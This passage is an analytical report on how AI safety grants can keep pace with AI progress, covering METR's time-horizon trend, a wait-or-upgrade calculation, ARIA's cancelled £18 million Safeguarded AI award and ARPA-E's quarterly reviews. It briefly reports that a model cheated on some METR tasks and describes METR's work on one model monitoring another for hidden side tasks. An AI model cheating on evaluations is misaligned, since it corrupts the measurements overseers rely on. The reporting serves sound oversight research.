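# Funding AI safety research when AI advances faster than the grant cycle: grant length, reviews and stopping rules

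## Why a grant can be out of date before it ends

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Researchers test what a system can do, look for signs that it deceives its users, and design ways for people to keep control of it. Many work at AI companies, but those at universities, nonprofits and small independent groups depend largely on grants from governments and philanthropic foundations. These funders took their procedures from older sciences, where the object of study, such as a protein, changes little while a grant runs. Three years after a team applies for a grant, the AI models named in its application will have had several generations of successors, so a project that goes exactly to plan can deliver an answer about systems that nobody uses any more.

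A grant cycle runs from a funder's call for proposals to the end of the funded work. Researchers apply by a deadline, outside experts and usually a panel read the applications, and the funder tells applicants its decision. The funder and successful applicants then agree on a budget and sign a contract. The time to decision runs from the deadline until applicants hear the result, while the time to award runs from the deadline until the contract is signed. Most teams can hire people and begin work only after signing.

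Within this cycle, a funder makes three choices that affect how well a grant can keep up with AI. The first is the commitment length, which is how long the funder promises money for, regardless of whether it pays all at once or in tranches (parts released only after a review or a set date). The second is the timing of milestone reviews, which are scheduled checks of the project against results both sides agreed on in advance. Funders call a milestone "go/no-go" if missing it puts the project's continuation in question. The third is the stopping rule, a condition stated in advance under which funding ends early, which some funders call a "kill criterion".

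Most stopping rules exist to catch failing projects. An overtaken project is different because it may be meeting all its milestones even though advances in AI have made its result less valuable. A funder can also stop a project before work begins. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cancelled an £18 million AI safety competition before making the award. How often funders should expect to face such decisions depends on how far AI advances within one grant cycle.

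### How far AI moves in 45 months

The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers proposed to express an AI system's ability as a length of time. They timed human experts on a set of tasks, set AI agents to the same tasks, and asked how long a task could be before an agent failed at it half the time. That length is the agent's 50% time horizon. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. In simplified form:

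P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a success probability of one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

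In January 2026 METR recalculated its estimates with more tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at five hours and twenty minutes. That is a ninetyfold rise in less time than an ordinary three-year grant lasts.

The horizon's doubling time depends on the start date. From 2019 to 2025 it was 196 days, or about 6.4 months, which METR rounds to 7. For models since 2023 it was 131 days, or 4.3 months, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. For models since 2024 it was 89 days, but this estimate uses fewer models and has no reported confidence interval.

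Suppose a funder takes 9 months to award a grant and the work then lasts 36 months. The 9 months is an assumption, because real award times range from days to many months. The whole cycle lasts 45 months, and dividing that by the doubling time gives the number of doublings in one cycle.

| Trend | Doubling time | Doublings before work starts (9 months) | Doublings in the whole cycle (45 months) | Growth of the time horizon |
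|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 1.3 | 6.4 | about 86 times |
| Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 2.1 | 10.5 | about 1,400 times |
| Since 2024 | 2.9 months | 3.1 | 15.5 | about 45,000 times |

In the middle row, AI's time horizon doubles twice between the deadline and the team's first day at work. The right-hand column is less reliable, because nobody knows whether any of these trends will last another 45 months, and the bottom row mainly shows how much extrapolation magnifies a small difference in the doubling time.

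METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds in the second half of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes tasks far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot and describes the growth of some capabilities as still exponential. A doubling time of a little over four months therefore remains a fair working figure at the end of 2026.

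Even a well-informed forecaster can misjudge the pace of AI progress by a wide margin. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had already been estimated at about 12 hours, although the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

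That width comes from a shortage of long tasks. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January suite. Of the suite's 228 tasks, 31 take a person 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31, relying on estimates for the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 tasks take 16 hours or longer. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tested it in June 2026. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not endorse any of the three figures.

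METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A funder working out how many doublings fit into a grant needs the doubling time, which is the more certain of the two. The doubling time could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

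A more serious limit is the narrow range of tasks. Nearly all come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different absolute levels. Agents also did worse on messier tasks, and much safety research is messy in the same way.

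### What goes stale and what lasts

An 86-fold, or 1,400-fold, increase in AI time horizons over a grant cycle does not show that a safety result loses value by the same factor. Successive doublings of the time horizon are not equal steps in AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader point that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as a thermometer does. A funder who cannot use the scale to measure how much AI has improved can hardly use it to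 measure how much value an old research result has lost.

What matters more is which features of a particular AI system the result depends on.

Findings about particular models go out of date fastest. METR ran a randomised trial of whether AI tools helped experienced open-source programmers, and found that tools using the models of early 2025 slowed them down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), new data suggested by February 2026 that more recent models sped programmers up materially. The trial design had also become less reliable. Some programmers refused to take part or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and many now ran several agents at once, so the time spent on one task was no longer a useful measure.

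Old findings can also become impossible to repeat. When METR recalculated its time horizons, it redid only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. Such findings still have value, but it depends on timing. A warning about a widely used model can be very useful in the month it appears, but hardly useful at all as the final report of a three-year grant.

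Even specialists can publish only so fast. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate one model, and its page, last updated in May 2026, listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models still without a time horizon. A university team takes much longer because it must also win a grant, hire staff and pass peer review.

Methods can outlive the models on which researchers first tried them. METR, for example, has applied the same definition of the time horizon to models from GPT-2 in 2019 to those of 2026, although it has constantly had to replace the tasks. In January it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number of long ones, but the progress report covering that winter already described the new suite as nearly saturated. A method like this carries over to new models only if somebody pays to maintain it, and a grant that ends with the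 first publication does not cover that work.

METR's work on monitoring is designed to apply to later models in another way. In its experiments, one AI model reviewed another's actions and flagged hidden side tasks, and the researchers studied how detection depended on the relative strength of the two models. Future models will be stronger in both roles, but the relation between relative strength and detection may still hold. Researchers will have to test that on later models.

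Theory, tools and trained people last longest. Inspect, an open-source framework for running AI evaluations, comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. METR had built its own system, Vivaria, in 2023, and moved to Inspect with the January update. When METR ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, the time horizons barely differed. But Vivaria was also a tool, and METR replaced it in under three years, so how long a tool lasts probably depends largely on wide adoption and steady maintenance. At least three people, Brian Goodrich, Nikola Jurkovic and Elizabeth Barnes, worked on both the 2025 paper and the November 2026 update, by which time the models in the original paper were long obsolete.

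A small calculation from 1999 is an example of theory that has lasted. The computers it was about are obsolete, but its algebra applies directly to the next question a funder might ask, which is whether to start now.

### The wait calculation

If research tools improve this quickly, a funder might do better to hold the money and start the project later with better tools. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona, works out when waiting makes sense for large computations. It assumes that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months. Someone who buys a machine today uses it until the calculation is done, while someone who waits can start with a faster one.

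Let W be the number of months a project would take at today's productivity, T the number of months in which productivity doubles, and s the delay before starting. After the delay the work goes 2^(s/T) times as fast, and the tools then stay fixed. The project is finished after

s + W × 2^(−s/T) months.

A further month of delay costs one month, and it shortens the work by W × 2^(−s/T) × (ln 2)/T months. Delay pays as long as the second number is larger than the first. At s = 0 this means that waiting pays only if

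W > T / ln 2.

This threshold, c, equals T/ln 2, or about 1.44 times the doubling time T. If a project would take W months when started now, and W is greater than c, the best delay is c × ln(W/c) months. Beyond that point, waiting longer shortens the work by less than the time spent waiting. The work then takes c months, so the project finishes c × (1 + ln(W/c)) months from now.

If computers double in speed every 18 months, a calculation that would take less than 26 months on current computers will finish soonest if it starts immediately. One that would take 41.2 months will finish soonest if it is put off for a year, but the delay saves only three and a quarter months.

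Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006) applied similar reasoning to starships, where travellers who leave later in faster ships may overtake those who leave early. *The Incentive Trap* (Futility Closet, 2020) quotes an example in which technology grows by 1.4% a year and the destination is 6 light years away. The best plan in that case is to leave in about 635 years, and the journey then takes 145 years.

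Both calculations depend on the growth trend. *Simulations* (2012), which restates the computing version for physicists, warns that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. In a passage that Centauri Dreams reproduces, Kennedy warned travellers not to put off departure in the hope of a sudden breakthrough beyond the known rate of growth.

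Suppose for now that research productivity doubles every 7 months, as the time horizon did over 2019 to 2025. The threshold c is then 10.1 months. A 36-month safety project is much longer than that, so it would finish sooner if it started later. The best delay is about 13 months, after which the work takes about 10 months and the project finishes at about month 23, instead of month 36 if it started now.

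A starship cannot change its engines on the way, but a research team can change its AI model on a Tuesday afternoon. If the team starts now and always uses the best tools available, its speed at month t is 2^(t/T), and the work it has completed by then adds up to c × (2^(t/T) − 1). Setting this equal to W gives a finishing time of

c × ln(1 + W/c) months,

which for the same project is about 15. Upgrading beats the best delay by more than seven months. It also wins in general: whenever W is greater than c, which is the only case in which waiting helps, 1 + W/c is smaller than e × W/c, and so the upgrading team finishes first.

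Upgrading takes time because a team has to rerun its baselines and check that old and new results are comparable, as METR did when it changed systems. In this example, the team could spend seven months on such work and still finish sooner than with the best delayed start. The terms of the grant may be a bigger obstacle. If the budget fixes the computing and software in the first year, or the contract names the models to study, the team can't upgrade, and a project that could finish in 15 months takes 36.

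### Whether research speeds up as fast as AI does

The calculation so far has used the doubling time of the time horizon as T, which is its weakest assumption. An agent that can handle tasks twice as long does not necessarily let a team do twice as much research per month.

The closest look at the real effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The AI developer Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its data and staff, then redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The main conclusion is public. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most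 of the acceleration.

This gives a rough estimate of T. The midpoints of that earlier period and the year after it are about 16 months apart, so if research output per month doubled between them, T is about 16 months. At the upper end of METR's interval, T is about 10 months, and at the lower end it is about 42.

| Research productivity doubles every | Threshold c | Finish after the best delay | Finish when starting now and upgrading |
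|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months | 6 months | month 17 | month 12 |
| 7 months | 10 months | month 23 | month 15 |
| 10 months | 14 months | month 28 | month 18 |
| 16 months | 23 months | month 33 | month 22 |
| 42 months | 61 months | month 36 (no delay) | month 28 |

Delaying the start of a 36-month project makes it finish sooner only if productivity doubles in less than 25 months. At the central estimate of 16 months, the best delay is ten months. The project would then finish less than three months earlier, which is a small gain given that nobody on it learns anything during the delay.

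Grantees may well see slower growth than Anthropic does, because an AI company has internal models that outsiders cannot use and vastly more computing power. Mowshowitz concedes that one could argue from public models alone that the rate of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump. However, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reads the twofold speed-up as evidence against a strong form of the bottleneck view, which holds that scarce computing power would already have cancelled the gains from extra AI labour. Davidson still thinks that such a bottleneck could appear later.

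Measures of research activity overstate progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers who contribute code faster, run more experiments, and can hand an AI system well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But the company expects overall progress to increase by less than these measures, because research has many other bottlenecks. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled this effect, though some colleagues disagree with the analysis. If coding takes half of a team's time and AI makes it instant, the team can at most double its output, because the other half of the work still has to be done.

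Asking the researchers themselves is of limited help. Anthropic used a staff survey in a February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) found that the answers provided little evidence because of the sample size and the framing of the questions, and because METR's earlier work had shown that people are poorly calibrated on such matters.

Results on real research tasks also fall well short of the benchmark. In November OpenAI published figures on how its agents perform on work from its own staff. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the same release with extrapolations from METR's data. At an 80% success rate, the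 extrapolation gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which was therefore about 12 minutes. An 80% threshold is a harsh test if some of the tasks are impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But Naam also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, and the wait calculation depends on growth.

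In one of METR's new tasks, which is very close to safety research, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff judged none of them useful. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. This kind of work is therefore starting to speed up, though it is some way behind coding.

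A typical safety project includes both work that AI speeds up and work that it doesn't, so the order matters. Suppose AI doubles the speed of half of a 36-month project every 7 months, while the other half (such as recruiting test subjects or negotiating access to a company's models) takes 18 months regardless. If the team delays its start by the best amount, it finishes at about month 34, a gain of two months. A team that starts at once and does the AI-assisted half first, upgrading its tools as it goes, finishes at about month 28. A team that can do the slow half first starts the AI-assisted half when the tools are six times as productive, and finishes at about month 21.

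## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: a competition stopped before award

ARIA, the British agency behind the cancelled £18 million competition, funds high-risk research. Parliament created it on the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives individual managers a budget and wide freedom to spend it. By late 2025, ARIA had recruited 16 such managers, launched nine programmes and committed £400 million, according to Sifted, a news site covering European start-ups.

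The UK government's policy statement *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), published before the agency existed, describes the manager's job with a hypothetical example. An engineer with plans for a flying personal transport device receives £20 million over five years and can start and stop projects as evidence comes in. Each decision needs only two approvals, from her office's director and the chief executive. Most government programmes, by contrast, have to fix their objectives and forecast their economic effects well in advance.

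ARIA calls these managers programme directors. They serve for three years, with a possible two-year extension. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* argues that a fixed term forces them to cut projects that are not working. Experts inside and outside ARIA review proposals, but the director leads the selection and has to justify it only within the agency. Few public funders have given one person so much freedom to respond to changes in a field, and the field changed a great deal during the Safeguarded AI programme.

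### AI that has to come with a proof

ARIA gave Safeguarded AI £59 million and made David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, its first director. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, started from a weakness in the usual ways of testing AI. Evaluators put a fixed set of questions to a model, or skilled users try to provoke it into dangerous behaviour. If they find a problem, they know that one exists. If they find none, they have learned little about all the inputs that nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every plausible situation:

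for every C in I, P(unsafe outcome, starting from C) ≤ p

Here I is the set of plausible starting conditions, which may be infinite, and p is the risk people have agreed to accept. A mathematical proof can establish such a statement, but no finite number of tests can. The proof requires a model of where the AI will act, such as a power grid, and a specification of what counts as harm in that model. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the specification is that the AI must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

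An AI system then searches for a proof that a particular controller meets the specification, and a small, simple program checks the proof. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper. Because people can verify the checker, they don't have to trust the AI that found the proof. They still have to trust the model and the specification, so human teams would audit both.

Dalrymple hoped for a demonstration on a power grid and, beyond that, for governments and companies to agree to use very powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. They might agree if they came to believe that gatekeepers could make such AI safe within 15 years and could meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

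The programme had three technical areas. Tooling, which ARIA first called scaffolding, develops the languages and software for writing models and checking proofs. The machine-learning area would adapt the best available AI models to write the mathematical models, search for proofs and train controllers that pass the checks. The applications area would test the results in real industries. ARIA sought about ten applications teams in its August 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), and issued two calls for the machine-learning funding in 2025.

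| Part of the programme | Planned funding | Planned recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling, plus anything not listed below | about £26 million (the remainder of the £59 million) | many research and software teams |
| Machine learning, phase 1 | £1 million | up to 5 teams, for 3.5 months |
| Machine learning, phase 2 | £18 million | one organisation, 2026 to 2027 |
| Applications, phase 1 | £5.4 million | about 10 teams, to March 2026 |
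| Applications, phase 2 | £8.2 to £8.4 million | 2 to 4 teams |

ARIA designed parts of this plan for a changing field. Dalrymple expected the theorists in the tooling area to be ready to change their first research question, perhaps every quarter or even every month. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* pages list 22 funded theory teams, so the programme would lose little if one of them chose the wrong direction. The machine-learning area was a much larger bet, because almost a third of the budget was to go to a single organisation for two years.

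### The £18 million competition

Dalrymple thought that the machine-learning work, if it succeeded, would also make AI easier to misuse. ARIA therefore wanted it done in a British non-profit with strong security and a board whose only duty was to humanity. Companies and universities could not host it directly, but they could set up affiliated non-profits.

Few teams could plan such an organisation in a few weeks. In April 2025, ARIA opened the first of the two calls, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offering up to five teams a share of £1 million to fund three and a half months of work on a full proposal. ARIA warned that it "may choose to fund zero teams" for the main award if it was not confident enough in any of them.

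The main call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened on 25 June with a deadline of 1 October. Proposals had to be 30 to 50 pages long and answer five technical and nine organisational questions. Applicants had to show that other funders would add at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award. Work would run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, when the programme would also end.

Among its technical questions, ARIA asked applicants to choose measures of progress and find out how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on them. It then asked how the scores would change over two years, both through the team's own work and through "generic AI capabilities improvements". Each applicant therefore had to estimate how much of the promised result would come about without the grant.

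That share was likely to be large. METR measured a doubling time of 4.3 months for AI's time horizon, based on models since 2023. At that rate, the time horizon would double about five times between Dalrymple's thesis of February 2024 and the planned start of work, and another five or six times before the funding ended.

### "What if we just stop it right now?"

ARIA explained its decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview with Dalrymple published on 28 November 2025. ARIA probably made the decision about two months earlier, since Dalrymple described it as coming very close to the application deadline.

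The failed forecast was about AI in general. Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable on release than expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. Dalrymple was reacting to four or five models, which is better evidence than one surprising release. But Dalrymple gave no figures in the interview for what had been expected, so outsiders cannot tell how large the error was.

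To Dalrymple, a dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable than when the programme began, because many of the capabilities it would develop were likely to "come online soon by default", as AI companies built them for their own reasons. Dalrymple thus thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team.

Dalrymple mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" It had not occurred to Dalrymple that ARIA could abandon the selection so late, but he quickly agreed. The three then called Ilan Gur, the chief executive, who said, "Great, let's do it."

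So the decision took the agreement of the director and two senior managers, one of whom had proposed it. This closely matches the two approvals in the government's 2021 example. Formal power is not always enough to stop a competition. Dalrymple had the authority to recommend a stop and good reasons for one, but was going to complete the selection anyway because it was under way and would probably end with no one chosen.

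### Where the money went

ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the money made that work more ambitious and faster. The tooling area was fully funded by then, and the programme was still due to end in late 2027.

Ammann had meanwhile succeeded Dalrymple as programme director. Dalrymple stepped down after almost three years and stayed on as technical adviser. ARIA promised the tooling teams that their contracts, funding and objectives would not change.

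The applications teams had less certainty. ARIA confirms on the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, that early in 2026 it cancelled a second competition, the planned phase 2 for applications in physical systems such as power grids. It let the phase 1 projects run to their scheduled end and considered extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well. One of these teams had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains to find out where AI with guarantees would be useful.

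ARIA gave another reason for this cancellation. The original plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would keep the most dangerous AI away from the public, in which case a gatekeeper would be a much safer way to offer its benefits. ARIA wrote that rapid progress had falsified that hypothesis. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, a much more modest goal than changing how the world uses it.

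The new applications area begins with cybersecurity. In its May 2026 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA offered £20 million to teams that use AI to write security software along with mathematical proofs that the software behaves as specified. That is more than twice the sum planned for the cancelled applications phase, so at least some of the money must have come from elsewhere. The terms also differ sharply from those of the machine-learning competition.

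| | Machine-learning award, June 2025 | Cybersecurity call, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | one organisation, £18 million | 3 to 6 building teams at £2.5 to £3.5 million each, one attacking team at £2 to £3 million |
| Length of proposal | 30 to 50 pages | at most 5 pages |
| Planned time to decision | 47 days | 30 days |
| Commitment length | 24 months | 10 to 15 months |
| Regular checks | quarterly reports | a new target every 8 weeks |
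| Doublings of the time horizon between checks, at 4.3 months each | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The interval between checks has not shrunk much. The bigger change is that teams now agree a new target at each check. The organisation that won the £18 million would have agreed its milestones at the start and reported against them. Now a cybersecurity team builds and verifies a piece of software for six weeks, an attacking team tries to break it for a week, and the builders agree a new target with ARIA in the eighth week. If AI progress makes a target too easy, the team should lose no more than eight weeks on it.

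ARIA first planned to review later applications about once a month, but its current funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists quarterly batches. A team that narrowly misses a cut-off can lose three months, a quarter of the time left before projects must end in November 2027.

ARIA's mission is to change what people think is possible, and its applications call of August 2024 explicitly excluded verified software on the grounds that AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. Less than two years later, the agency made verified software the centre of its applications work.

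According to the May 2026 call, people needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system. The call also reported that off-the-shelf AI models could now write verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one of a benchmark's three languages, though only 27% in the hardest. Claude Opus 4.6 had also found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Attackers will get such tools too, and verified software is worth more when attacks are easier to carry out. But the 2024 objection still applies, because when AI makes work this much easier, others may do it without a grant.

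### When a result will arrive anyway

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award even though no Safeguarded AI project had failed, whereas the American energy agency ARPA-E has terminated projects for missing milestones. The case also differs from the wait calculation, in which the same team does the same work later, because Dalrymple expected somebody else to do most of the work.

The reasoning is easier to examine if one writes down what the grant would buy. Suppose a grantee would deliver a result in month G and companies would deliver a similar one in month D. Then

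value of the grant = v × max(0, D − G) + q,

where v is the value of having the result one month sooner, and q is the value of anything that only the grantee's version would offer, such as open code or independent control. The machine-learning team would have finished by month 24. If companies needed 36 months, the grant would bring the result forward by a year. If they needed only 12, the first term would be zero, and the whole case for the grant would rest on q.

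Dalrymple's 2025 argument was about D. The success of ordinary models on verified programs suggests that the argument was sound for software, where companies have their own strong reasons to improve. It is less clearly right for physical systems. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and treated the search for alternatives as a central task for the tooling teams. Dalrymple had said only that "many" of the capabilities would arrive by default. ARIA has not published a breakdown by objective, which would have shown whether a smaller award for the remaining capabilities made sense.

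The interview contains much less about q. Both 2025 calls had required a non-profit with its own board and strong security, which companies will not supply by default. ARIA may have decided that such a body was no longer worth £18 million because its security would protect little once several companies were selling similar capabilities. That would be a reasonable argument, but Dalrymple did not make it in public.

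ARIA moved the money from work that competes with AI companies to work that gains from their progress. Better AI models would replace the fine-tuned models that the £18 million was meant to produce, but they would make a proof checker more useful by giving it more proofs to check. Dalrymple also expected AI companies to train on ARIA's open-source tools, which would make their next models better at using them. Choosing projects this way is sensible, provided the companies do adopt the tools.

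### What the stop saved, and who paid for it

Stopping cost ARIA little because it had not signed a contract, so it had no grantee to compensate and no half-finished work to write off. It had spent at most the £1 million for phase 1, less than 6% of the main award, and had described that phase as partly a way to reduce the risk of spending the larger sum.

Stopping a few months later would have cost much more. If ARIA had signed in December 2025 and the winner had spent the money evenly over 24 months, £4.5 million would have been spent by the following summer. ARIA would also have been closing a new non-profit whose staff had perhaps moved to Britain to join it, and whose other funders had put in £3.6 million.

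Applicants bore costs that do not appear in ARIA's accounts. Phase 1 paid for one or two full-time people per team for three and a half months. That is three and a half to seven person-months, a fair guide to how much work ARIA thought a good proposal required. The competition was also open to teams without a phase 1 grant, which had to do the same work at their own expense. They also had to ask outside funders for conditional promises and, ideally, get written commitments from future staff. If ARIA decided to stop the competition only days before the deadline, applicants had already done nearly all of this work.

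The total is hard to estimate because Dalrymple did not say how many teams had applied or were about to. The applicants were not necessarily worse off than if the process had continued, since ARIA would probably have rejected them all in November or December. But a review just before the main call opened in June could have spared the unpaid teams most of the writing. Dalrymple's doubts rested on a year of surprising models, and some of that year had already passed by then.

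The cancellation also left the programme's tooling teams without their main customer and the planned maintainer of their code. Under the original timetable, the machine-learning organisation would approve the requirements for the tooling software in May 2026 and take over its maintenance in the summer of 2027. Ammann's thesis still lists maintenance of the tools after 2027 as an open question. A funder that stops one part of a connected programme should also consider the effect on the other parts, even when the part it stops has not begun.

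### Objections and outside scrutiny

ARIA had no published stopping rule for this situation. It had warned that it might fund nobody, but that warning was about the quality of the teams, so a strong team could reasonably believe it had a good chance. The call already asked for baseline scores and for forecasts of what general AI progress would add. ARIA could have used these to set a rule, announcing that it would cancel the award if off-the-shelf models seemed likely to reach the target scores before the end of 2027.

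ARIA has not answered this criticism directly. The nearest thing to a reply is Dalrymple's praise for an agency that lets directors change course "before the picture is complete". Even a crude stopping rule would have told applicants that the subject itself was at risk, so they could have decided how much unpaid work to put in, though a rule written in April might have used the wrong measure by October. On its current funding page, ARIA reserves the right to make no awards in a review cycle, pause the call or close it early. This warning is fuller than the one in 2025, but it still does not state the conditions under which ARIA would take these steps.

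The decision also relied mainly on a new forecast by Dalrymple, who had underestimated AI progress when designing the programme. All four people in Dalrymple's account worked at ARIA. Yoshua Bengio, the programme's scientific director, had been available to advise the phase 1 teams but does not appear in the account. Ammann's later support for the new direction is not an independent check either, since Ammann took part in the original conversation.

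However, ARIA designed its system around individual judgement, and a committee would probably have taken longer than the few weeks left before a contract. ARIA could also have partly reversed a mistaken decision to stop. If companies had failed to deliver by mid-2026, it could have opened a smaller competition, although the winner would have had little more than a year to work.

A deeper worry is that ARIA left work relevant to safety to the companies whose products it was meant to make safe. They may build the parts that sell and neglect the rest, or keep their best systems to themselves. ARIA's cybersecurity call answers that people can use AI for speed without trusting it, because a small checker can verify a proof no matter which system found it. This answer is strong for proofs, but it does not cover specifications, which can leave out a real danger and which AI increasingly helps to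 write. Ammann concedes that the benefit of the approach still depends on how aligned and reliable AI systems are, and plans to keep watching whether they remain steerable through 2030.

Outsiders have few ways to examine any of this. Ministers exempted ARIA from freedom-of-information requests, arguing that a small agency should not carry the burden. In return, the UK government required an annual report to Parliament and a yearly audit by the National Audit Office, which checks public spending. The audit is supposed to cover whether staff use their freedoms in the public interest, but ARIA never made this award, so there is little spending to examine. Ministers also promised that ARIA would publish what worked and what did not in its funding methods. The interview with Dalrymple partly does this, and it is unusually frank about who said what.

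Parliamentary committees have questioned ARIA's leaders several times. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee heard Gur and ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, in November 2024. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee heard both men on 3 September 2025, four weeks before the competition's deadline (*Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025). The Lords committee questioned Fisher, Gur's successor, on 8 September 2026, in the only one of these three hearings held after the cancellation. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reports an exchange about why so many of ARIA's partners are American.

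## ARPA-E: quarterly reviews and early terminations in 440 energy projects

The American agency ARPA-E (Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy) reviews its projects every three months and decides whether each should continue as planned. Congress created the agency within the Department of Energy in 2007 to develop energy technologies that industry was unlikely to take on alone. It was also modelled on DARPA. By 2017 it had about 15 programme directors and a budget of about $280 million a year.

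Funders rarely let outsiders study their internal records, but ARPA-E did because the law provided for an independent evaluation once the agency had operated for six years. The National Academies, scientific bodies that advise the American government, published the evaluation as *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). It draws on anonymised applications, reviewers' scores, quarterly reports and project results.

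### Who has to suggest stopping

The U.S. Code's *Advanced Research Projects Agency—Energy* (2017) requires the agency's director to end programmes that are not achieving their goals. A programme is a group of projects that tackle the same technical problem. Programme directors have a duty to recommend restructuring or ending individual projects. The National Academies call this an "authority and obligation" when a project fails to meet expectations. Congress amended the law in 2020, but the U.S. Code's notes on the amendments list no change to either duty.

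The law contains no stopping rule, so a programme director could recommend ending a project after one missed milestone or after five. But it does make the director responsible for raising the question of whether to stop. At ARIA, that question came up only because a colleague asked Dalrymple about it.

### Negotiated milestones and coloured ratings

After ARPA-E selects a team, the team negotiates its budget, timetable and milestones with the programme director. The average award is $2.3 million. Projects are planned to last from six months to four years, and most take two to three. ARPA-E then sets aside the money for the whole project from that year's budget, because Congress might give the agency nothing the year after. ARPA-E can still end the project early.

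Teams still waiting for their money are more vulnerable. When the Department of Energy began checking its funding against the administration's priorities, the uncertainty delayed the projects of teams that ARPA-E had selected and caused staffing difficulties, according to GAO's *Department of Energy*, a report by Congress's auditors.

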